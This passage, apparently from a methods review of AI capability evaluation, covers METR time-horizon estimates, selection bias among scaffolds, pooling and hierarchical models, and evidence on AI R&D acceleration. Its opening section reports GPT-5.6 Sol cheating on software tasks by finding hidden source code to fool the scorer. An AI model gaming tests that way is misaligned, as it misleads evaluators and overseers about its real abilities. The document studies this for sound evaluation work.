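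Discarding data can also remove the most useful tasks. METR says that doing so left several informative long tasks with no data in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Failures on long tasks keep the fitted curve from extending too far, and without enough of them the upper limit rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

### What METR could conclude

How to count cheating runs depends on what the estimate is meant to measure. A company that wants working software gains nothing from a program that only fools the tests, so it should count cheating runs as failures. A researcher who wants to know what GPT-5.6 Sol could do if cheating were impossible needs to know why it cheated, because discarding those runs gives the right estimate of that ability only if the model cheated at random. Counting cheating runs as successes measures how well the model gets past METR's scorer. Finding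 hidden source code takes skill that matters to anyone worried about models escaping their test environments, but the length of the software task is a poor measure of that skill.

The 11.3-hour figure is not a guaranteed lower bound either, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success. METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Rerunning the tasks with clearer instructions and closed loopholes would probably be more informative than adding attempts under the same conditions.

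METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The estimate depended too heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, one figure was calculated without several important tasks, and the largest was well beyond the suite's reliable range. A range of 11.3 to over 270 hours accurately describes how much the figures disagree, but it is too wide to estimate the model's ability with any precision.

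METR judged the risk from other evidence, using benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This conclusion depends on the accuracy of those scores and on the assumption that the trend continued. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the post, although METR says it did not change any conclusions because of the review.

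### Ranges from analysis choices

Even when everyone agrees which runs succeeded, the result can depend on the analysis. In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much its time horizons depend on statistical choices. The note focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the top-scoring model. That model was closest to the limit of the task suite, so its estimate depended most on the shape of the fitted curve.

METR's standard analysis estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. With only private tasks, whose instructions and solutions METR has not published, the estimate fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes. Leaving out the public tasks usually changes a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%.

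Almost all of the difference came from the five tasks in METR's suite that come from RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that involved training a small chat model, while Opus 4.5 never did. All five tasks are public, so one possible explanation is that Opus 4.6 had seen the solutions during training. However, Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that it had memorised the main ones. Most of the RE-Bench tasks also ask the model to improve a program or a result as much as possible, which Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at.

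Removing the public tasks lowers the estimate from 12 hours to 7. The change excludes possible leaks, but it also leaves the suite with less of the kind of work that this model does well. METR's researcher suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can influence a horizon. Both figures are defensible, and a report can give them as a range if it explains that the private tasks are a somewhat different mix.

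The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. When METR tried about ten alternatives to its standard curve, the horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks.

METR demonstrated this by changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR had already acknowledged that a more flexible curve would be better, but it wanted its method to be easy to understand (METR, 2026).

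One alternative gives every model the same slope, allows only the horizon to differ, and puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes. METR compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. The shared slope made the best predictions, which is a reason to give the 8-hour estimate more weight than the 12-hour one, although several other curves performed similarly well.

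A range shouldn't include results known to be wrong. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software contained a term that made every curve slightly too flat, and correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR was right to replace the old figures, because they weren't a reasonable alternative estimate.

Nguyen and Fithian examined another assumption, that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. They fitted a flexible curve shared by 26 models and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the estimates changed substantially, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals, which shows that a confidence interval doesn't necessarily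 cover the results of a different analysis.

For the strongest models, their curves almost coincided. This is compatible with METR's finding that Opus 4.6 is especially sensitive to the choice of curve, because the standard curve in their comparison already used the same slope for every model. In METR's note, switching to a shared slope lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by more than three hours, and the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of that switch.

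### Errors in the human times

METR's note also estimates that 80% of individual human completion times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' time estimates fall within a factor of four.

These errors don't cancel out, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose times METR has overestimated, for the same reason that the top scorers on a difficult exam are often people who were lucky that day. A model that solves these tasks gets credit for longer work than it did. When METR capped every task at eight hours, the horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%.

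METR then tried a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). Since nobody can remove the errors from the data, the method adds more and observes what happens:

1. Estimate how large the errors in the human times are.
2. Add random errors of various sizes, and fit the horizon again each time. METR made 200 altered data sets for each size.
3. Fit a curve showing how the horizon changes as the errors grow.
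4. Extend that curve backwards to the point where there would be no errors.

The correction reduced METR's standard-curve estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. This result is very uncertain because it extrapolates to a situation that nobody has observed. When METR added as much error as it thought the data already contained, the horizon estimate rose by between zero and 150%. METR could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

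| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Same slope and correction | 7 h 51 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only and correction | 5 h 20 min |

Multiplying these reductions together gives the wrong estimate. The shared slope lowers the standard estimate by about 30% and the correction lowers it by 36%, so multiplying them would give about 5 hours 20 minutes. Refitting the data with both changes gave a higher figure, 7 hours 51 minutes, because errors in the human times have much less effect when every model has the same slope. An evaluator who combines several assumptions has to recalculate the estimate for each combination.

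All of these alternatives lower the estimate, so 12 hours is the top of this range. Allowing for people's failed attempts would raise the estimate. The increase that ErnestScribbler found in the reanalysis of 29 November 2026 would put Opus 4.6 at about 15 to 18 hours. METR's note listed failed human attempts among the untested changes, so its range leaves out at least one reasonable assumption that would raise the estimate.

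If the human times were all too long or all too short by up to a factor of 2.3, the figure from the same reanalysis, Opus 4.6's time horizon could be anywhere from roughly 5 to 28 hours. Random errors in individual times matter much less, because they partly cancel across tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data. If METR did, the longest tasks would take an average professional longer than the recorded times, and the doubling time of horizons could also change.

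### The critics and the choice of tasks

Some critics think METR's intervals are too wide for its estimates to be useful. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. A task-by-task comparison might still show a difference between the two models, as it can with protocols A and B. The criticism is stronger for short-term trends, since a reader cannot tell from a few points on the chart whether progress has sped up over the past few months.

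A comment on *how to game the metr plot*, a December 2025 post by shash42, makes a similar complaint about the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran from under 2 hours to over 20. Another comment replies that the exponential trend appears with many different curves. Both comments can be right, because an error that raises or lowers every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. This helps explain why ErnestScribbler found the trend much more stable than the individual horizons.

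In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the data themselves. He argues that METR timed a small, biased sample of people, and that the tasks are unlike real software work because, for example, they are scored automatically and don't require the model to work with anyone else. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

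An evaluator can turn the complaint about timing into a range by estimating how much the horizons would change if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. The factor of 2.3 gives some idea of how much. The uncertainty is large, but a horizon between 5 and 28 hours is still far longer than the few minutes METR measured for GPT-4.

In its March note, METR agrees that the tasks are the main problem, and considers the choice of tasks a more important source of uncertainty than any choice of analysis, often by a factor of two in either direction. The suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. If the tasks at some length suit a model, as RE-Bench suited Opus 4.6, the model's horizon can change considerably. METR adds that the time a task takes a human is a very imperfect measure of how difficult it is for an AI model.

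According to the note, METR's confidence intervals already account for the choice of tasks. METR (2026) offers some support for this, since the new horizons for 14 models in its January update generally fell within the earlier intervals. But the old and new suites shared many tasks, so this was not a demanding test. METR computes the intervals by resampling its existing tasks, so they can't reflect the kinds of work that the suite leaves out.

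Witkin's complaint about realism is therefore harder to express as a range. METR could estimate the effect of particular differences between its tasks and real work by writing tasks that, for instance, require teamwork or penalise mistakes. Until someone does this, there is no second result to form the other end of the range, and a report should state that the horizon applies to self-contained, automatically scored software tasks.

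## How are estimates of the same quantity combined?

In the invented example, protocols A, B and C gave clean scores of 38%, 46% and 41%, which average about 42%. Whether the average is useful depends on what the scores estimate. If each score is a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the model, the evaluator should take the highest and correct for the upward bias from selecting it. If all three are unbiased estimates of the same success rate, a weighted average is more precise than any one of them.

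### Several lower bounds on one maximum

Suppose an attacker can run all three protocols. Averaging the scores would let a weak protocol lower the estimate. If the evaluator added a fourth protocol with a token limit so tight that the model solved only 5 tasks, the average would fall from 42% to about 33%, although the model would be just as capable as before. The highest score would still be 46%.

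If the evaluator takes the highest score, a single faulty protocol can determine the result. If cheating runs counted as successes, protocol C would score highest, at 50%. The evaluator should therefore read the top-scoring protocol's successful transcripts with particular care.

An attacker who can try every protocol on every task, and can recognise a success, may do better than any one protocol. Suppose B solved 46 of 100 tasks, A solved two that B missed, and C solved five that neither A nor B solved. Together they solved 53, so 53% is the better lower bound for this attacker, before allowing for sampling error. This estimate needs no correction for selecting the highest-scoring protocol, provided the evaluator decided to combine the three before seeing the results.

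### Why the best score tends to be too high

Protocol B may have come first partly through luck. Suppose all three protocols had a true success rate of 42%, and the evaluator ran each on its own 100 tasks. Each score would then have a standard error of 4.9 points. The highest of three independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score would average

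42 + 0.85 × 4.9 ≈ 46%

That is B's actual score, so B could have scored 46% without being any better than the others. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The bias grows with the number of protocols. If ten protocols all had a true rate of 42%, the best score would average about 50%. With fifty, it would average about 53%, and there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one score reached the developer's 55% threshold. The evaluator therefore has to count every protocol they tried, including any they left out of the report.

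The bias is smaller when one protocol is better than the others. If the true rates were 38%, 46% and 41%, the best score would average about 47%, only one point too high, because B, which has the highest true rate, would usually score highest.

Ordinary confidence limits have the same problem. A 95% lower limit for a protocol chosen in advance is too high 5% of the time. If evaluators try three equally good protocols with independent errors and report only the highest limit, that limit is too high 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), because it is too high whenever any of the three is.

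Correcting for selection can lower an estimate substantially. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) reanalysed an experiment on whether offers to match donations increase charitable giving. Its corrected estimates for the most successful offer were below the lower end of the ordinary confidence interval.

### Correcting for the choice

The simplest remedy is to choose the protocol using some tasks and estimate its success rate on others. The evaluator could run all three protocols on 50 of the tasks, then run only the most successful one on the other 50. This takes 200 attempts instead of 300. If the tasks come in families, each family should go entirely into one half, since otherwise the second half isn't a fresh test.

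Splitting has two costs. The evaluator is more likely to pick the wrong protocol with only 50 tasks, and the final estimate ignores half the data. If B won on the first half and scored 46% on the second, its 95% lower limit would be about 34%, compared with 38% for the uncorrected limit on all 100 tasks. (The limits in this part use the textbook formula, which is accurate enough for 46 successes in 100.)

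Simultaneous limits use all the data. The evaluator makes each limit strict enough that all of them hold together 95% of the time. For three independent protocols, each limit has to hold 98.3% of the time, because 0.983³ is 0.95. This raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.12, and B's limit becomes

46 − 2.12 × 5.0 ≈ 35%

When all three lower limits hold, the limit for the highest-scoring protocol also holds, whichever protocol that is. The limit falls slowly as the number of protocols increases. A score of 46% would support a lower limit of about 33% if it were the best of ten protocols and 31% if it were the best of fifty.

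Protocols can also differ in how precisely the evaluator has measured them. Suppose a fourth protocol is so expensive that the evaluator runs it on only ten tasks, and the model solves six. Its 60% is the highest score, but its standard error is 15 points. Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, handle this by correcting each estimate for its precision before choosing among them:

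lower limit = the largest value of (score − k × standard error)

With four protocols, k is 2.23. The expensive protocol's limit is then about 25% and B's is 35%, so the evaluator would report B's. A preliminary step removes protocols that are too far behind to be the best. k is smaller when fewer protocols remain, so adding an obviously poor one does little harm.

A smaller k gives a corrected estimate instead of a confidence limit. Chernozhukov and colleagues choose k so that, in large samples, the estimate falls below the true maximum at least half the time. They use this criterion because an exactly unbiased estimate of a maximum is impossible in general. For the original three protocols, k is 0.82, so the estimate is 46 − 0.82 × 5.0, or about 42%.

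Andrews and colleagues instead ask how surprising the winner's score is, given that it won. To win, protocol B had to beat C's 41%. If the protocols are independent, B's possible winning scores follow a normal curve cut off below 41%. The corrected estimate is about 44%, the true rate at which B's score of 46% would be the median of this truncated curve. The corrected lower limit is about 30%, the true rate at which a winning score would have only a 5% chance of being 46% or higher.

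| Method (invented example) | 95% lower limit for protocol B |
|---|---|
| No correction | 38% |
| Simultaneous limits for three protocols | 35% |
| Choose on 50 tasks, estimate on the other 50 | 34%, if B scores 46% again |
| Truncated curve, given that B beat C | 30% |

The truncated-curve limit is so low because B won narrowly. If neither rival had scored above 30%, the limit would be about 38%, the same as with no correction. The simultaneous correction, by contrast, lowers the limit by the same amount however clear the win. Andrews and colleagues therefore also propose a hybrid, which applies the truncation within a slightly wider simultaneous interval. In their simulations with ten and fifty candidates, the hybrid intervals were typically shorter than the simultaneous ones.

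For a handful of protocols with similar scores, simultaneous limits seem the best choice because they are easy to calculate and explain. If the evaluator can obtain new tasks, running the highest-scoring protocol on them would be even better.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) argues that the right correction depends on the decision-maker's objective. An evaluator who only wants to choose a scaffold can pick the top scorer and ignore the bias in its score, but one who will compare that score with a threshold needs to correct it.

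These calculations treat the protocols' scores as independent, but A, B and C ran on the same 100 tasks. An unusually hard set of tasks would lower all three scores without changing which was highest, so picking the highest causes less bias than it would with separate tasks. If the correlation between the scores were 0.75, the average bias for three equally good protocols would halve, from about 4 points to 2. Simultaneous limits would still be valid, though more conservative than necessary. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction that allows for any dependence between candidates and adapts to the amount of selection bias.

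### Several estimates of one rate

Averaging is the right approach when every result is an unbiased estimate of the same quantity. Suppose a second team repeats protocol B on 400 new tasks of the same kind, and the model solves 160 of them, or 40%. Both teams have estimated s(B), and the second estimate is more precise because it uses more tasks. The usual way to combine them is inverse-variance weighting:

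pooled estimate = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

Here xᵢ is a score and SEᵢ is its standard error. The standard error of the pooled estimate is 1/√(Σ wᵢ). For the two teams, the result is 41% with a standard error of 2.2 points. Adding up the counts, which gives 206 successes in 500 tasks, produces almost exactly the same result.

This formula can badly distort the pooled estimate when success rates are very low or very high, because the estimated standard error is then small. The protocol with the tight token limit, which solved 5 tasks in 100, would get more weight than A, B and C together and would lower the pooled estimate to 19%. A protocol with no successes would get infinite weight. Adding the counts avoids this distortion, but it does not justify including a broken protocol.

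Before pooling, the evaluator should check whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. The standard check is Cochran's Q, named after the statistician William Cochran:

Q = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pooled estimate)²

If k results differ only through sampling error, Q averages k − 1. For example, if we treat the clean scores of A, B and C as if they came from separate tasks, the pooled estimate is 42% with a standard error of 2.8 points, and Q is 1.3. Sampling error alone would give about 2, so there is no sign of excess scatter.

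With 100 tasks, Q can reliably detect only large differences between the protocols, so a low Q is weak evidence that they are equally good. The evaluator also has reason to expect a difference, because B had ten times A's token budget.

Suppose the evaluator had found the same three rates using 1,000 tasks for each protocol. Q would be 13.4, and chance alone would produce a value that high only about once in 800 times. The protocols would clearly have different success rates, so the evaluator would have no single rate to estimate.

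A random-effects model replaces the single rate with a distribution. It assumes that each protocol's true rate comes from a population of protocols with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published a simple way to estimate τ in 1986:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σ wᵢ − Σ wᵢ²/Σ wᵢ)

If this is negative, the evaluator sets τ to zero. For the three protocols with 1,000 tasks each, τ is 3.7 points. Each weight becomes 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²), which makes the weights nearly equal. The mean is still 42%, but its standard error is 2.3 points, whereas it would have been 0.9 points if the evaluator had ignored the differences between protocols.

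More tasks would hardly reduce the standard error. Even with unlimited tasks, it would be τ/√3, or 2.1 points, because three protocols are a small sample of those an evaluator might have tried. Three protocols also give only a rough estimate of τ, and using a t-distribution to allow for that widens the 95% interval for the mean to about 32% to 52%.

The mean estimates the average success rate across protocols like those the evaluator tried. A company might use it to predict its staff's average success if each of them will set up the model in their own way. A researcher might use it to compare two models without depending on one scaffold. Both would also benefit from looking at τ, the spread of the true rates across protocols. If those rates are normally distributed with this mean and spread, about 95% of similar protocols would have success rates between 34% and 49%.

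This reading requires the three protocols to be roughly a random sample of the set-ups people will use, and evaluators seldom choose protocols that way. The mean is the wrong quantity for an attacker who can pick the best protocol. Evaluators also cannot use the spread to predict how well a new scaffold will work, because it may supply something that all the earlier ones lacked. For example, they could not have predicted from a τ of 3.7 points the gains that GPT-6 Astra made on ARC-AGI-3 when the scaffold preserved its reasoning.

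### Comparing protocols on the same tasks

Treating A, B and C as independent makes Q easy to calculate but hides real differences. Suppose A and B both solved 36 tasks, A solved 2 that B missed, B solved 10 that A missed, and both failed the other 52. B leads by 8 points. If the scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of that lead would be 7.0 points and the 95% interval would run from about −6 to 22, so the evaluator could not tell which protocol was better.

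With shared tasks, only the 12 on which the protocols disagree matter, and B solved 10 of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two protocols:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 0.77 in this case. This reduces the standard error to 3.4 points and gives an interval from about 1 to 15 points. B is therefore probably better than A, even though the same scores showed no excess scatter when they were treated as independent.

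Paired analysis helps more when the same tasks tend to be easy under both protocols. If the two scores have equal standard errors, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of their difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang in which paired analysis was several times more powerful than comparing averages. If the tasks come in families, the evaluator should calculate the difference on each task and then cluster the standard error of those differences by family.

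Sharing tasks makes the average across protocols less precise, even though it makes the differences between them more precise. If every pair of protocols had a correlation of 0.77, the standard error of the pooled 42% would be about 4.5 points, compared with 2.8 if they were uncorrelated and 4.9 for a single protocol. An evaluator who ignored the shared tasks would be overconfident about the average and would miss differences between the protocols.

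Comparing many protocols in pairs brings back the problem of multiple chances, because three protocols give three comparisons and ten give 45. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) proposes fitting one statistical model to all the results, with an average score for each AI model and a random effect for the difficulty of each question or cluster of questions. With two AI models, this gives the same answer as Miller's paired method. Mandujano Reyes applied it to six open models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about which of two models ranks higher are reliable only when the analysis accounts for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

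### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model extends the random-effects idea to several levels, such as attempts within tasks, tasks within families, and families within a field. It estimates all the levels together, so results from one group help estimate the others.

The UK AI Security Institute has developed a Bayesian version with accompanying software. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe models that, in their simplest form, give group j a success rate pⱼ with

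log(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) = μ + σzⱼ

Here μ is the overall level, σ is the spread between groups, and each zⱼ comes from a standard normal distribution. Modeling the log-odds keeps every rate between 0% and 100%. Because the model is Bayesian, the evaluator also specifies a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible they consider different values of μ and σ before seeing the results. The software then draws thousands of samples from the posterior, which is the prior updated on the data. The middle of those samples gives an estimate, and their spread gives its uncertainty.

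The estimate for each group moves from its own score towards the overall mean. This is called shrinkage, and for protocol B it is roughly

B's estimate = mean + (B's score − mean) × τ²/(τ² + SE²)

A protocol's estimate depends more on the other protocols' estimates when it has less data. With 1,000 tasks and a τ of 3.7 points, the multiplier is 0.85, and B's estimate falls from 46% to 45%. With 100 tasks and the same τ, the multiplier is 0.36, and B's estimate falls from 46% to 43%.

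Shrinkage also reduces the winner's curse because it lowers high scores, but Andrews and colleagues warn that it fully removes this bias only if the assumed distribution matches the real one. They tested a common form of shrinkage on estimates of economic mobility in American neighbourhoods and found that it reduced the bias for the top-ranked neighbourhoods but did not eliminate it.

A hierarchical model with no further information treats protocols A, B and C as interchangeable, so it pulls the estimate for B towards the one for A. This assumption can easily fail. B is the same scaffold as A with ten times the tokens, so A's lower score is no reason to find B's less credible. It would be better to include the token budget as a predictor and to share information across tasks.

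Luettgau and colleagues varied reasoning effort on GAIA, a test of general assistants. They ran o1 and o3-mini at up to four levels, with ten attempts per task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview with no extra reasoning. On most of the 165 tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. An ordinary binomial model fits such results poorly, so the researchers used a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary more from task to task.

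More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but had no clear effect on hard ones. A single average across models and tasks would have hidden this difference, which matters when deciding where to use a limited number of tokens.

The researchers also compared three statistical models by how well each should predict new data. The beta-binomial model with reasoning effort did better than a binomial model without it, and they took this as evidence that effort matters. But the two models also treat variation between tasks differently, so the comparison cannot show whether including effort made the difference. The estimated effects of effort for each model are more direct evidence.

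In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. An average over all the questions would be about 78%, mostly because there were so many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two fields. The researchers prefer this estimate, which is reasonable if both fields matter equally, but it measures something different from the 78% average, which gives every question equal weight. Statistical methods cannot determine how much weight coding should get.

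### How much the prior matters

The prior has little influence when there is plenty of data, but three protocols with 100 tasks each provide almost no information about σ, so the prior largely determines how far B's estimate shrinks. If σ were 0.1, the protocols' true rates would typically differ from their mean by about 2.4 points, and B's estimate would be about 42%. If σ were 0.5, they would differ by about 12 points, and B's estimate would be 45%. Both values of σ are plausible, and Luettgau and colleagues use priors on both scales in their examples.

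They argue that a prior at least makes the evaluator's assumptions explicit, so that others can criticise them. They recommend using mildly informative priors, which rule out absurd values without overriding the data, and checking what results the prior predicts before any data come in. An evaluator with few results should also run the analysis under two or three reasonable priors and report a bracketed range if the answers differ. For protocol B that range would be 42–45%, before allowing for sampling error.

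They recommend the method particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where ordinary formulas are unreliable. The prior also has the most influence in these evaluations, so an estimate from 15 attempts may be stable mainly because of the prior.

One of their rules for comparing AI models seems unsafe. They treat two models as different if their 95% intervals do not overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. A model with very few results could have an interval wide enough to contain almost any other, so an evaluator following the rule would call the two models equivalent without knowing whether they are. Two models can also differ even though their intervals overlap, as A and B do. A better test is to subtract one model's rate from the other's in each posterior sample and report the distribution of the difference.

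NIST, the US standards institute, applied similar statistical models to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. These generalized linear mixed models, which combine fixed and random effects, gave much the same accuracy estimates as simple averages, but with narrower intervals, when their assumptions were sound. The intervals are narrower because the method makes extra assumptions about how question difficulty and ability combine, though the fitted model provides some ways to check them.

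The fitted model also estimates how difficult each question is, which can expose faults in a test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for AI models, so weighting the questions by those labels would have reflected that difficulty poorly.

Sometimes nobody has recorded which tasks belong together. Llewellyn and Gray's *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* groups prompts by text similarity and uses the groups in a Bayesian hierarchical model. On tests of how well models resist hostile prompts, this method reduced the average error of the performance estimates by 4% to 73%.

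*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents an evaluation package that uses conventional confidence intervals rather than Bayesian methods, though the paper acknowledges that one of its own recommendations favours the Bayesian approach. It considers the choice between the two much less important than reporting uncertainty at all, which evaluators commonly fail to do. That is probably right for large benchmarks, where the methods nearly agree. But with a few protocols and a few dozen tasks, evaluators should state which method they used and, if it was Bayesian, which prior.

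## What if benchmarks, trials and workplace data disagree?

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example also runs a trial. Fifty amateurs attempt a dangerous task with the model's help, and fifty others attempt it with only the internet. Six succeed in the first group and four in the second. The evaluator now has a benchmark score of 46% under protocol B and a trial result of 12%. Their average, 29%, doesn't estimate anything, because the first is how often the model succeeds alone on test tasks and the second is how often amateurs succeed with its help on a real task. The trial was meant to measure the difference between the groups' success rates, 12% and 8%, which is four percentage points.

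Every formula for pooling results assumes that they estimate the same quantity or, in a random-effects model, quantities scattered around a mean of interest. Benchmarks, trials and workplace records usually don't meet this assumption. An evaluator can still judge the results together by choosing one target quantity, then assessing what each result measures, whether it probably overestimates or underestimates the target, and how much weight it deserves.

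### How fast are Anthropic's models improving?

The fullest recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

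The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI built the original index to combine scores from many benchmarks into one number. Like item response theory, the index estimates model ability and test difficulty together. METR found that Anthropic's models have gained AECI points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

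The interval does not include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of analysis. When METR varied the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make 1.4 a poor estimate for Anthropic.

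The statistical model sets the size of a point on the index, much as the scoring of IQ tests sets the size of an IQ point. A different but equally reasonable scale could therefore give a different ratio.

Epoch AI's own index shows no recent acceleration across the industry. The best score from any developer has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. This is compatible with METR's result if Anthropic was catching up, or if its fastest gains are in models it hasn't released. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But those models first appeared in September 2024, within METR's baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025, so the finding does not support a further acceleration after that period.

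### Staff who say they are 12 times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company.

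A pooling formula does not account for this. Suppose the polls' figure of 12 had a 95% interval of 10 to 14.4 (an invented interval). Combining it with AECI's 1.9 by inverse-variance weighting, using logarithms because both are ratios, would give about 7.5. The polls would get most of the weight because many people gave similar answers. A random-effects model would weight the two almost equally and give about 4.8. Neither result describes the pace of Anthropic's progress or the productivity of its staff.

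The two results could both be correct. Suppose half the time needed for an improvement is staff work and half is waiting for experiments to run. If AI speeds up the staff work 12-fold and leaves the waiting unchanged, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54% of what it was, so progress is about 1.8 times as fast.

Self-reports can also be wrong about how AI affects the respondent's own work. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had sped them up by 20%. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report gave little weight to the company's staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and earlier research showing that such answers are badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

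Although METR rejected a piece of that report's evidence, it agreed with the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. It relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

Records of what staff produced don't depend on what staff believe, but they have other problems. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his modelling and conclusion.

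In a textbook model called Cobb–Douglas, an eightfold rise in code produces a smaller rise in research output. If coding is a share *a* of research work, and staff keep dividing their time in the same way, research output rises by a factor of 8 to the power *a*. That is 2 if *a* is one third and about 2.8 if *a* is one half. The true gain is smaller if AI writes longer code for the same job. The company's rate of progress also depends on compute, not just on researcher output.

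### Anthropic's lower figures

Anthropic had published several estimates below METR's 1.9, but most of the gap disappears when each is described correctly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that Anthropic publishes with a new model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which is consistent with 1.9. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The 1.7 and the 1.9 therefore share most of their data, so their closeness is not independent confirmation.

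The August risk report is harder to reconcile. Publicly, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

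METR's suggestion is sound reporting practice. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is an upper bound, so it needs an upper confidence limit below 2. If the 1.97 had about the same relative error as the AECI estimate, the chance that the true value was below 2 would be about 54%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would raise that chance somewhat, but the published wording included neither the estimate nor that belief.

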